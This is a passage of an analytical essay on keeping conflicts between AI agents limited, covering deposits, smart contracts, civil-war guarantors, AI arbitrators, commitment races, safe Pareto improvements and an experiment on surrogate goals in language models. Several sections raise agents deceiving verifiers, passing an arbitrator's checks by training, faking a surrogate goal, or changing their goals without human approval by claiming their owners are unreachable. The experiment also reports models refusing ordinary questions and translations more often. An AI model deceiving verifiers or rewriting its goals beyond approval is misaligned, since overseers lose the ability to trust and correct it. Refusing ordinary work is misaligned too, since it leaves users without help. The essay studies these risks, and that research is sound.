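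Mutual escalation also remains stable. If each side expects the other to stay out and escalate, joining and staying out are both worth 20. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* summarises another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that suggests a remedy. For any equilibrium in which no player randomises, an outsider can make the equilibrium choices each player's best move whatever the others do, by promising payments only for outcomes that then never happen. Here it could promise 5 to any side that joins alone. Joining would then be worth 25 against an opponent that stays out and escalates, compared with 20 for staying out. Both sides would join and the outsider would pay nothing, provided both believed it would keep its promise.

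Under the rule, the mediator escalates even against an opponent that stays out and holds back. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) considers mediators that can also respond to what the non-joiners do. Such a mediator could hold back against that opponent, but joining would then be worth 40 in the table's middle column, and an agent that expected its opponent to hold back could get 60 by staying out and escalating. The mediator would also need to know the opponent's action before choosing its own, which would be hard in a fast fight.

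With more than two agents, a group might abandon the mediator together. Two allies could do this to attack a third agent, although neither would gain by leaving alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz concentrated on equilibria that also withstand these joint departures. The number of groups a designer has to consider, counting single agents, grows exponentially, from seven among three agents to 1,023 among ten.

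In the theoretical version, the mediator makes each player's move, but governments are unlikely to let an outsider fly their drones. A weaker version might be enough, in which the gate on each side's weapons blocks escalation until the mediator sends a signed release. The mediator would send one only to a side whose opponent had refused to join. But if B joined and then attacked with weapons that have no gate, A would need its release quickly, and B would try to jam the signal. If the gate opened whenever it lost contact, B would have no reason to jam the signal, but an ordinary radio failure could then cause an escalation.

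### How large a deposit has to be

Each side can deposit something valuable with a third party before the fight, then get it back if it keeps to the limit or lose it if someone proves a breach. This doesn't require anyone to control the weapons. The third party can keep a violator's deposit even if the breach has left the victim unable to retaliate, whereas repeated dealings between the two sides cannot guarantee punishment in that case.

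Suppose nobody responds to a breach during the fight, but there is a probability d that someone proves it afterwards. Escalating gains 20 and loses the deposit D with probability d, so it brings no expected net gain if D is at least 20/d. If d is 0.5, for example, the deposit must be at least 40.

This assumes each side still has an even chance of winning within the limit. If A's chance has fallen to 10%, A gains 60 from unanswered escalation, so the deposit must be at least 60/d.

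| Chance of proving a breach | Deposit needed at the outset | Deposit needed when A is losing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 60 |
| 70% | 29 | 86 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 |
| 25% | 80 | 240 |
| 10% | 200 | 600 |

If a violation has a 50% chance of being proved, the deposit needed to keep a losing side within the limit is larger than the prize. Poor principals could not raise that much, although a wealthier ally might do so for them.

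A deposit can also make up for a weak inspection. If A's check catches a quarter of cheats in time for A to escalate too, B gains only 10 on average by cheating. A deposit of 20 is then enough if there is a 50% chance of proving that B cheated.

False convictions increase the deposit needed. If an honest side loses its deposit with probability f, the deposit must be at least 20/(d − f). With d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, that is 50, and honest sides lose 5 on average. If nobody receives the forfeited money, the arrangement beats all-out war only while f is less than half of d. Above that, honest sides lose more than 20 on average to mistaken verdicts, which leaves them with less than the 20 they would get from all-out war.

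Giving the money to the victim would compensate it and cancel these average losses, but it would also reward false accusations. With a deposit of 50, B could gain more by framing A than the 40 it expects from an honest limited fight. Destroying the money, or giving it to a charity that neither side controls, would avoid this.

The terms must also let a victim fight back without losing its deposit. If a side lost its deposit of 40 for any escalation, then B, under attack, would get 20 − 40 = −20 by responding and 0 by holding back, so the deposit would protect the attacker. The holder therefore has to know who escalated first, which may depend on clocks that differ by less than a second.

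### Smart contracts and the reporting problem

A bank could hold the deposits, but each side would worry about the government whose laws bind the bank. A smart contract can hold them without a bank. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can change it. Both principals pay into the contract, and its code returns the money at a set time unless it receives proof of a breach. Neither side can withdraw its deposit early, even if it is losing.

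Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that people already use decentralized commitment devices, and that many studies show them coordinating software agents against opponents with a lot of money at stake. They also warn that existing ways of making commitments have problems with privacy and integrity, and that mediators and users may behave strategically.

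A smart contract can enforce a payment reliably, but its code can only check what is recorded on the blockchain, such as a signature or a date. Somebody has to report a strike across a river. A gains from denying any breach, and B gains from reporting one, true or not, if the penalty weakens A.

A panel could vote on disputed reports. If five reporters each reach the right answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The advantage shrinks if all five rely on the same satellite images. A side about to lose a deposit of 40 would pay up to 40 in bribes to reverse the verdict, or about 13 to each of three reporters. To deter this, each reporter would need more than that at stake, in a deposit of its own or in future income from the job.

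A verified gate on a weapon could also sign a record of each strike, and the contract could compare the records with the limit. This works only for weapons that have a gate, and a cheat would use others. The contract could treat a missing record as a breach, so that a side couldn't withhold records that show one. But B might then destroy A's drones or jam their radios, and A would lose its deposit. A long deadline for sending records would help with jamming, but not if B had destroyed the drone.

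### Evidence from guarantors in civil wars

People have long used outside guarantors, mostly to keep the peace after fighting stops. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that a commitment problem explains why only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. After a civil war, the two sides must disarm and merge into one state, after which neither can punish a breach or survive an attack. An outside power can protect them during this dangerous period.

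Of the 41 civil wars she studied, 17 had serious peace talks. An outside power guaranteed the treaty in six of those, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 11 wars with talks ended in a lasting settlement, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, and in both, neither side could launch a surprise attack. Across all 41 wars, the correlation between a guarantee and a settlement was 0.84. The next strongest factor, a military stalemate, had a correlation of 0.38.

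Walter gives three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping its word, be willing and able to punish either side, and show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where a new attack would hit them. The guarantor's commitment could be smaller when the settlement itself contained more protections. Ethiopia's emperor gave little more than a personal promise to back Sudan's 1972 settlement, which gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement contained far fewer protections, and 14,000 American troops backed it. A limit that leaves both agents with reserves could probably rely on a weaker guarantor too, because the reserves would give each agent some protection.

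Six cases are a small basis for such a strong result, and some of Walter's coding decisions favour it. She counted a massive foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, which makes success part of the definition. She counted Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. If that agreement is counted as a failure, guarantees succeeded in five cases out of six, still far better than two out of 11. The five-year test misses later collapses, such as Sudan's return to civil war in 1983.

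Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee deals that would have held anyway. Walter's theory fits separatist wars less well. A side that gains its own state can keep its army, so the theory implies that these wars should be easier to settle, but only one of the seven ended in a settlement. The totals also depend on which wars are counted. In another count, limited to the most violent wars from 1940 to 1992, she put the share that ended in a settlement at 29%.

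In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars. International peacekeepers went to 41 of the 115, and 47 of the 115 ended in another war between the same sides. Peacekeepers go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison makes peacekeeping look useless. They went to more than 78% of the wars that ended in an informal truce and to only 11% of those that one side won, where peace is usually more stable.

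After adjusting for such differences, Fortna found that after 1989 peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by almost 70% while they were present. If she also credited them with peace that lasted after they left, the reduction was 84%. Over the whole period from 1947, the reduction while they were present was about a third, which could be due to chance. The next table gives her estimates for different kinds of mission after 1989.

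| Mission | Fall in risk while present | Fall in risk, including after departure |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 81% | 94% |
| Lightly armed peacekeepers, with consent | 86% | 83% |
| Broader missions, for example with election monitoring | 53% | 84% |
| Enforcement, with authority to use force | 43% | 73% |

These estimates rest on about 55 cases, and most of the differences between missions could be due to chance. Still, observers did at least as well as missions with authority to use force, which suggests that an outsider can help without being able to defeat anyone. For AI agents, this makes certifiers and deposits more promising than an armed enforcer.

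*How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld, 2022) examined UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012. Missions that made political, economic or legal benefits depend on compliance were associated with a lower risk of renewed war, whether or not they could use military coercion. Conditional benefits resemble a deposit, because a side that breaks the agreement loses something it would otherwise have. The finding is a correlation, and other differences between the missions may explain the lower risk.

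Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) criticised earlier work for recording only whether a mission was present, and argued that the number and type of personnel matter. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), Walter, Fortna and Lise Howard reviewed the field and found the link between peacekeepers and peace remarkably strong despite well-known problems. They want researchers to ask how, when and why peacekeeping works. *Peacekeeping*, an article in a Yale journal, calls the belief that peacekeepers help the two sides reach a settlement more wishful thinking than reality. Peacekeepers have been in Cyprus since 1964, for example, but war returned in 1974 and the island is still divided.

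Much of this evidence applies poorly to armed agents. Fortna chose not to study whether peacekeepers stop a war in progress, but a limit on force has to hold while both sides are fighting. Peacekeepers also rarely go to states with large armies, and they have never kept the peace in a civil war in China or Russia. The states most likely to deploy powerful agents are therefore the least likely to have accepted peacekeepers.

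### An AI arbitrator that rivals build together

If no existing state or institution could judge advanced agents, the agents or their makers might build something that could. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes such an arbitrator as an AI system far more capable than its clients, probably because it had much more computing power. It could read clients that could not read each other, and tell each one whether the others meant to keep their commitments. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

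This arbitrator would verify commitments without punishing anyone, so agents that disagree about what the rules should be might still accept it. They would only need to expect to benefit from being able to make believable promises. Some minimal rules against aggression could stop clients from using the arbitrator for extortion, much as a kidnapper can't get a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Extortion would also be difficult because verification takes some cooperation from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that it is real.

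The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI companies or safety organisations could start setting up such a third party, or AI systems could organise it themselves once they can communicate well enough. A single agent that others already trust unusually highly could also offer the service for its own benefit, much as a bank does. This last option would be the quickest to set up and the hardest to keep neutral.

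One objection is that an arbitrator may cost more than it saves. In our example, restraint leaves the two sides 40 better off in total than an all-out fight, so they would pay at most 40 for a verdict. An arbitrator that cost 1,000 a year to run would need more than 25 such disputes a year. It would also have to keep growing as its clients improved. As they settled their disputes, the gains from the remaining ones might not cover its upkeep. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that few bargains would still be failing by then, so the arbitrator would no longer be needed.

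A harder problem is that the arbitrator might not be able to understand its clients. Greater intelligence may not be enough, since no human could look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict what the animal would do next. The arbitrator would probably have to infer honesty partly from an agent's history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It might not need to be very good at this, because a certifier in our example has to catch only half of all cheats, or a quarter if the sides have also put up the deposit of 20 described above. But clients that knew its methods would train their agents to pass its checks.

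The arbitrator would also be an attractive target, because it would hold every client's secrets. A side that broke into it could learn an opponent's weak points and change the verdicts. A state could also gain control of it openly by supplying most of the chips, the electricity or the building. A more modest alternative is the AI inspector from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which would release only its conclusion. Both sides could examine this inspector and then freeze it, which they could not do with an arbitrator that had to keep growing, but a frozen inspector would fall behind its clients.

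Rivals could also do without a central arbitrator. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C could verify their promises through B. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this only a rough sketch. Such chains would quickly become less reliable as they grew longer. If each link gave the right answer 90% of the time, all the links in a chain of six would be right only 53% of the time, and all the links in a chain of seven less than half the time. B would also gain influence over A and C and might charge for its help.

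### When the enforcer is a threat

An arbitrator that only gives verdicts leaves the clients to act on them. An enforcer would be more dangerous. To deter a losing agent that expects its opponent not to respond, the enforcer must be able to impose a loss of 60, and it could use that power to demand almost 60 for itself from either side.

Walter's conditions make this danger worse because they require a guarantor with a strong interest in the outcome and enough force to dominate both sides. Syria met both conditions in Lebanon, where it sent 30,000 troops in 1976 and kept troops there until 2005. A guarantor with no interest in Lebanon would have been less likely to stay so long, but it might have left at the first serious attack.

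The problem would be larger if the enforcer were an advanced AI. It would have to be more powerful than every agent it policed, so the principals might be unable to switch it off. *The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several powerful AI systems is probably safer for humanity than a world with one, because people are less likely to lose control of their future. An AI enforcer strong enough to restrain all the others would come close to creating a world with one dominant system.

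Dividing the power to punish would reduce the danger. Suppose each of three guarantors can impose a loss of 10. Any two could together impose the 20 that deters a breach at the outset, while one acting alone could do much less harm. But two guarantors could still conspire, and agreeing to punish takes time. Even all three together could impose only 30, too little to deter a side that is losing badly.

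## Incompatible commitments, simulated conflict and surrogate goals

An agent that can prove it will keep to a limit on force can use the same means to prove that it will never accept less than 60% of a prize. If its opponent does this too, the two demands add up to 120% and neither agent can back down. The ability to make believable commitments can then cause the fight that both agents wanted to avoid. To reduce the damage, researchers have proposed that the agents replace the war with a simulated one or redirect threats towards something harmless.

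### Demands that cross in the post

Schelling illustrated the danger with two people haggling over a price. If each knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. If they haggle by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, and then no sale is possible. Baliga and Sjöström give a parallel from the 1750s, when France and Britain sent expeditions to the disputed Ohio River valley and built forts there to support their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but local commanders' decisions led to clashes, and neither side found a way to back down.

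Software can deliver a commitment quickly, but an opponent still needs time to verify it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification is slow, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other's is incompatible. But an opponent that knew this could win by demanding more, so each might still prefer an unconditional commitment.

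In Baliga and Sjöström's simple model of this race, two sides each hold half of a prize. Each can try to lock in a larger demand, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, it demands the most the other would give up to avoid war. If both succeed, they fight. When the attempt itself barely reduces a side's payoff, both sides try, and the probability of war is q².

Suppose q is 0.5 and a failed bargain between our two agents leads to an all-out war, worth 20 to each. An agent that succeeds alone can demand 80. If both try, they fight a quarter of the time and each expects 42.5, less than the 50 each would keep if neither tried.

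In another version, each side privately knows its own cost of making an attempt. The table shows this version applied to our agents, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| What a failed bargain leads to | Worth to each agent | Most that a lone committed agent can demand | Share of agents that try | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 40 | 60 | 22% | 1% |
| All-out war | 20 | 80 | 55% | 7% |
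| All-out war that costs each side 40 instead of 30 | 10 | 90 | 67% | 11% |

A more destructive war makes fighting more likely here, because an opponent who fears it concedes more, which makes trying to commit more rewarding. A believable limit on force makes fighting less likely. This result assumes that a committed agent knows exactly how much its opponent will concede, which is often untrue.

### Agents that commit in stages

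Players in that model commit at the same moment, as the principals do in a program game. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops this assumption. Its two agents interact before and after a time T, when both first know which program the other has finally committed to. After T, the programs report their demands and their fallback plans if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The agents then either divide the resource or, if their demands are incompatible, carry out the fallback plans.

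Before T, an agent can take three kinds of action:

- It can commit, fully or in part. For example, it might rule out accepting less than 50% and leave the rest of its program open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments, such as a server that both trust.
- It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

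An agent might close its communication channel to avoid pressure. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will follow it. B could exploit the delay by locking in a high demand, but only if B expects A to see the demand and adjust. If A makes itself unable to see the demand, B no longer has a reason to make it. But B can reason the same way, and if both agents stop listening, they may lock in incompatible demands.

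The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so an agent may be wrong about its opponent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their principals, who prefer different times but would both accept a third. Each assistant believes the other will probably give way if it submits a program that accepts only its principal's preferred time. Both submit such programs, and the principals never meet. This happens even though the programs can read each other and each assistant's choice was sensible given its beliefs.

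DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, partly credible commitments, interactions among more than two agents, and the choices of the developers who train the agents. He doesn't expect the first two omissions to change which remedies look most promising. That seems optimistic for armed agents, because a simulated war needs accurate information about each side's strength. The model is also qualitative, so it shows how agents could make incompatible commitments but doesn't estimate how often they would.

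### Binding devices that make threats more believable

Governments have already used automation to support threats of force. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, its sensors checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it would give launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

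Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) tested whether such systems make nuclear threats more convincing. The reasoning follows Schelling's image of a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. A leader might decide not to carry out a ruinous threat, but a computer would act regardless of the damage unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

In a September 2023 experiment, 800 British people read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. About half then read a version in which he threatened an immediate nuclear launch but kept the final decision for himself. The others read that an AI system would launch nuclear weapons automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British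 and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

Automation raised people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. Schwartz and Horowitz then ran harder tests on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 British MPs, which left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. They found some support in all three studies for the idea that automation makes threats more credible or more effective, but describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the MPs did not.

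These answers concern an imagined crisis in which readers were told that the threat was real. They suggest what people would infer from a verified automatic threat, but not how an opponent could verify one. Still, they support the worry that better commitment technology will serve coercion as well as restraint, since anyone who can build a system that never releases a weapon early can probably also build one that nobody can stop from releasing it.

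### Keeping the demands and changing the fallback

One response is to let agents make the same demands they otherwise would and change only what happens when those demands clash. DiGiovanni calls this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds whatever strategies the agents started with.

Let p be the pair of programs the agents would otherwise use, and let f be a rule that turns p into a new pair, f(p). The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some chosen set, each agent's payoff under f(p) is at least as high as under p. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in a 2022 paper on principals who delegate decisions to representatives. The principals cannot assign probabilities to how their representatives will play, so they look for new instructions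 that would leave everyone better off however the representatives play.

Agents that want to split a prize must agree on the shares, and they may disagree about what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to settle that dispute. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, A will demand 50% of the influence over a new AI system, while B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both agents could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands conflict, each will try to take over without using the device.

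A limit on force can be a safe Pareto improvement of this kind. If our two agents would otherwise fight an all-out war over incompatible demands, switching to a limited war raises each one's payoff from 20 to 40. DiGiovanni and colleagues write such changes as renegotiation programs:

```
RENEGOTIATION RULE
if the opponent's program does not renegotiate:
    follow the default program
otherwise:
    work out what the two default programs would do
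    if both programs propose the same improvement on that:
        carry out the improvement
    otherwise:
        follow the default program
```

The default program could demand 60 and escalate if refused. Adding the rule does not change the demand, so neither side has to give up its bargaining position to join.

### Replacing the war with a simulation

Simulated conflict uses the same idea to avoid fighting altogether. The agents bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they compute who would have won a war and honour the result. Two equally strong agents can each expect 0.5 × 100 = 50, compared with 40 from a limited war and 20 from an all-out one.

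When both sides agree on the odds, they could hold a lottery instead of fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties that would by default fight over some territory but instead give it to one of them at random, with each party's chance of getting it equal to its chance of winning the fight. If the sides disagree about the odds, a simulation could work them out from each side's forces. But either side could misstate its forces, as it could when negotiating a limit.

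A simulation also leaves the loser fully armed, so it could still go to war, like the loser of Powell's lottery. The agents could remove the loser's incentive for all-out war by giving the winner 80 and the loser 20, which leaves each side's expected payoff at 50. But a surprise escalation that went unanswered would still be worth 60 to the loser, so it would have to lose at least 40 for escalating, through a deposit or other penalty.

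DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents. Counting coup was a practice among Plains peoples of North America in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. He adds that these precedents differ from simulated conflict in important ways. In particular, neither shows that an army with a good chance of winning a real battle would reliably accept defeat in a substitute.

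### Aiming a threat at something harmless

A surrogate goal protects an agent's principal from threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that handles such decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and have the same chance of getting her way. If the agent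 refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

In a military version, suppose B demands 20 from A and threatens to wreck a port with missiles. If B did so, A would lose 50 and B would lose 10. A's agent gives in 40% of the time, and B always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. A then gives its agent the surrogate goal of preventing B from firing the same missiles into empty sea.

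| B's threat | B's average gain | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck the port | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 |
| Fire into the sea | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

B gains as much as before, so it has no reason to object, and the port is safe. A could instead commit never to give in to any threat, but this would leave B worse off and might lead both sides to refuse to back down.

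B is also indifferent between the two threats, so A needs to give B a reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. DiGiovanni suggests having the agent respond to a surrogate threat as it would to a real threat that would cost B slightly more to carry out. A threat to waste 9 on the sea would then work as well as a threat to spend 10 on the port, and B's average gain would rise to 2.6.

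This protects A only from violence meant to make A give something up. If B wants to destroy A's air defences because that would help it win, firing missiles into the sea is no substitute. Surrogate goals therefore seem better suited to threats during bargaining than to fighting in a war of conquest. They may also invite harmless threats from opponents that the law or their own scruples would have kept from attacking a port.

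### Why each side might refuse to join

By definition, a safe Pareto improvement makes no side worse off if every side adopts it and keeps its original strategy. But agents may choose more aggressive strategies once conflict does less damage.

Suppose A can have half of a prize worth 100 by asking for it, or can ask for 60 and risk a refusal. If a refusal would lead to all-out war, asking for 60 is better for A only if B gives way more than 75% of the time. If it would lead to a limited war, the threshold falls to 50%. If it would lead to a simulated conflict worth 50 to A, a refusal leaves A no worse off than asking for half, so asking for 60 is better if there is any chance that B will give way.

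Making conflict less destructive also changes B's choice. Giving way leaves B with 40, which is better than an all-out war but worse than a simulated one. If B stopped giving way, an A that was used to winning concessions would be worse off and might refuse to take part. Simulated conflict is therefore a safe Pareto improvement only if both sides bargain as though failing to agree would still lead to a real war.

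DiGiovanni proposes two possible tests of whether an agent has kept its demands steady:

- An agent passes the *participation independence* test if it demands the same whether or not its opponent joins the scheme.
- An agent passes the *foreknowledge independence* test if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its opponent would not join.

Suppose A offers to replace all-out wars with limited ones but demands 60 from opponents that join and 50 from those that don't. B gets 40 if it joins, whether it gives way or fights, but can get 50 if it stays out, so it stays out. Participation independence rules out this kind of penalty for joining.

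An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, A might demand 60 from every opponent because it expects most of them to join, when it would have demanded only 50 if it had expected none to. An opponent that stays out then faces a higher demand, and a clash with it leads to a real all-out war. Some researchers think agents must also pass the foreknowledge test, but DiGiovanni says the argument for this is less clear. Passing it has a practical advantage, since the agent will not make conflict more likely with opponents that have never heard of the scheme.

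### Finding a fallback that both accept

Two agents that both want a better fallback may still choose different ones. If A's program proposes a simulated conflict and B's proposes a limited war, the proposals don't match under the renegotiation rule, and the agents fight the all-out war. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program offer a list of acceptable outcomes. If A would accept a simulated conflict or a limited war, and B would accept only a limited war, the programs choose the limited war. If the lists share several outcomes, a rule agreed in advance picks one that no other shared outcome would improve on for both sides. Each program must be able to change its list after reading the other's program. Otherwise, a fallback that A added for stubborn opponents might replace a better result that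 a more flexible opponent would have accepted.

They prove that agents willing to use such lists can guarantee themselves a minimum payoff. Each side's minimum is the least it gets in any outcome that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. An agent can safely offer its opponent that minimum because the opponent gets no more from the fallback than from giving in completely, and so has no reason to provoke a clash.

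This guarantee is worth less when the possible deals are more one-sided. If every efficient deal gives each of our agents between 40 and 60, the minimum is 40, twice the 20 each would get by fighting. But if one agent could take the whole prize, the minimum is 0, and the theorem guarantees no more than the 20 from fighting. Limiting how much either side may demand could therefore make the fallback more valuable.

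The proof restricts what the agents believe, though they don't have to predict each other correctly. Each must be certain that opponents won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In the simplest version, this means that an opponent's program that doesn't reach a renegotiated agreement treats the agent's new program exactly as it would have treated the agent's default. The theorem also assumes that agents choose renegotiation when they expect the same payoff either way, that they choose their programs independently, and that the programs can read each other.

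### Open questions in the 2026 agenda

DiGiovanni questions several of these assumptions in his agenda. The 2024 proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, but an agent that commits first could announce its program to influence the other's choice. He reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when agents commit at different times, but says the details need checking.

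The assumption about punishment has a plausible defence. If A offers its fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against agents like A, those that do lose access to it. But B might check only whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from every agent that does. The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 paper's algorithm, which offers the guaranteed fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively it bargains. DiGiovanni thinks this is easy to fix but has not yet formally confirmed the repair.

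To verify that A's demands haven't risen, B has to know what A's program would have done if B had stayed out, a situation that never happens. B could run a short program to find out, but a large neural network is much harder to check. DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem. If A first changes its agent's goals and then leaves all the bargaining to that agent, B might only need to verify the change.

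In that case, it matters whether A adopts the surrogate goal before or after fixing its demands. An agent that already cares about the surrogate threats has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If A fixes its demands first, the principal setting them no longer expects to suffer if bargaining fails. Principals that lock in demands early could therefore lose the chance to use surrogate goals credibly.

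A safety rule could also block surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal afterwards. He suggests allowing an exception when no human can be reached. The exception would need careful checking, because a faulty or hostile agent might falsely claim that its owners were unreachable. An agent that can rewrite its goals is also harder to hold to a limit.

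The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether AI models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. So far, DiGiovanni has only observed informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had three versions. In the ordinary version of one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third version, it makes a pointless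 threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The aim was to make a model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before the change. The researchers estimated these rates from 20 sampled answers per scenario. They had to write the basic instructions carefully because some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

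They compared four methods:

1. In simple prompting, instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. In fine-tuning, further training taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
3. In three-step scaffolding, ordinary code called a model three times. The model detected whether a text contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.
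4. In a variant of the scaffolding, the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

The separate calls matter because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its input shows that the threat is harmless. If detection and translation work perfectly, the model at the last step receives an ordinary threat as input, so it has to respond as it would to any ordinary threat.

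The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 of the scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

| | Simple prompting | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
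| Answers to ordinary threats | Changed noticeably | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally no problem | No problem across models |
| Average change in situations where money might burn but nobody makes a threat | Just over 5%, or more than 10% without step-by-step reasoning | About 9% | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |
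| Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Fell sharply for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The money-burning situations came from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, which tested whether an agent would start protecting banknotes for their own sake, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burned them. The side effects of simple prompting depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 did not, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

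Three-step scaffolding did best overall, since it does not change the model's ordinary behaviour when the detector finds no surrogate threat. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. All the models named here date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might follow a simple prompt more reliably. The models could also only give in or refuse. A military agent could strengthen its defences or call on an ally, and the equivalent response to a harmless threat is less obvious.

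### Whether the threatener would believe it

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. Their experiment measured how the threatened agent responds, but no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the goal. Even if the agent responded to harmless threats exactly as it does to harmful ones, that wouldn't show that an opponent would choose the harmless threat.

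The opponent has good reason to doubt that a surrogate goal is real. In the port example, A loses an average of 8 each time it gives in to a surrogate threat and nothing when it ignores one. A would therefore gain by announcing a surrogate goal and secretly instructing its agent to ignore it. B would then fire missiles into the sea and get nothing in return.

Suppose B is unsure whether A's surrogate goal is genuine. A threat that wastes 9 is worth 2.6 to B if the goal is genuine and −9 if it is fake. B expects 2 from threatening the port, so it must be more than about 95% sure that the goal is genuine to prefer the wasteful threat. If A's agent treated a waste of 5 like a real threat costing 10, B would gain 5 from a genuine goal and lose 5 to a fake one, and B would need to be only 70% sure. Accepting the smaller waste makes threats more profitable for B and so probably more common. A would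 still come out ahead unless B made nearly five times as many threats.

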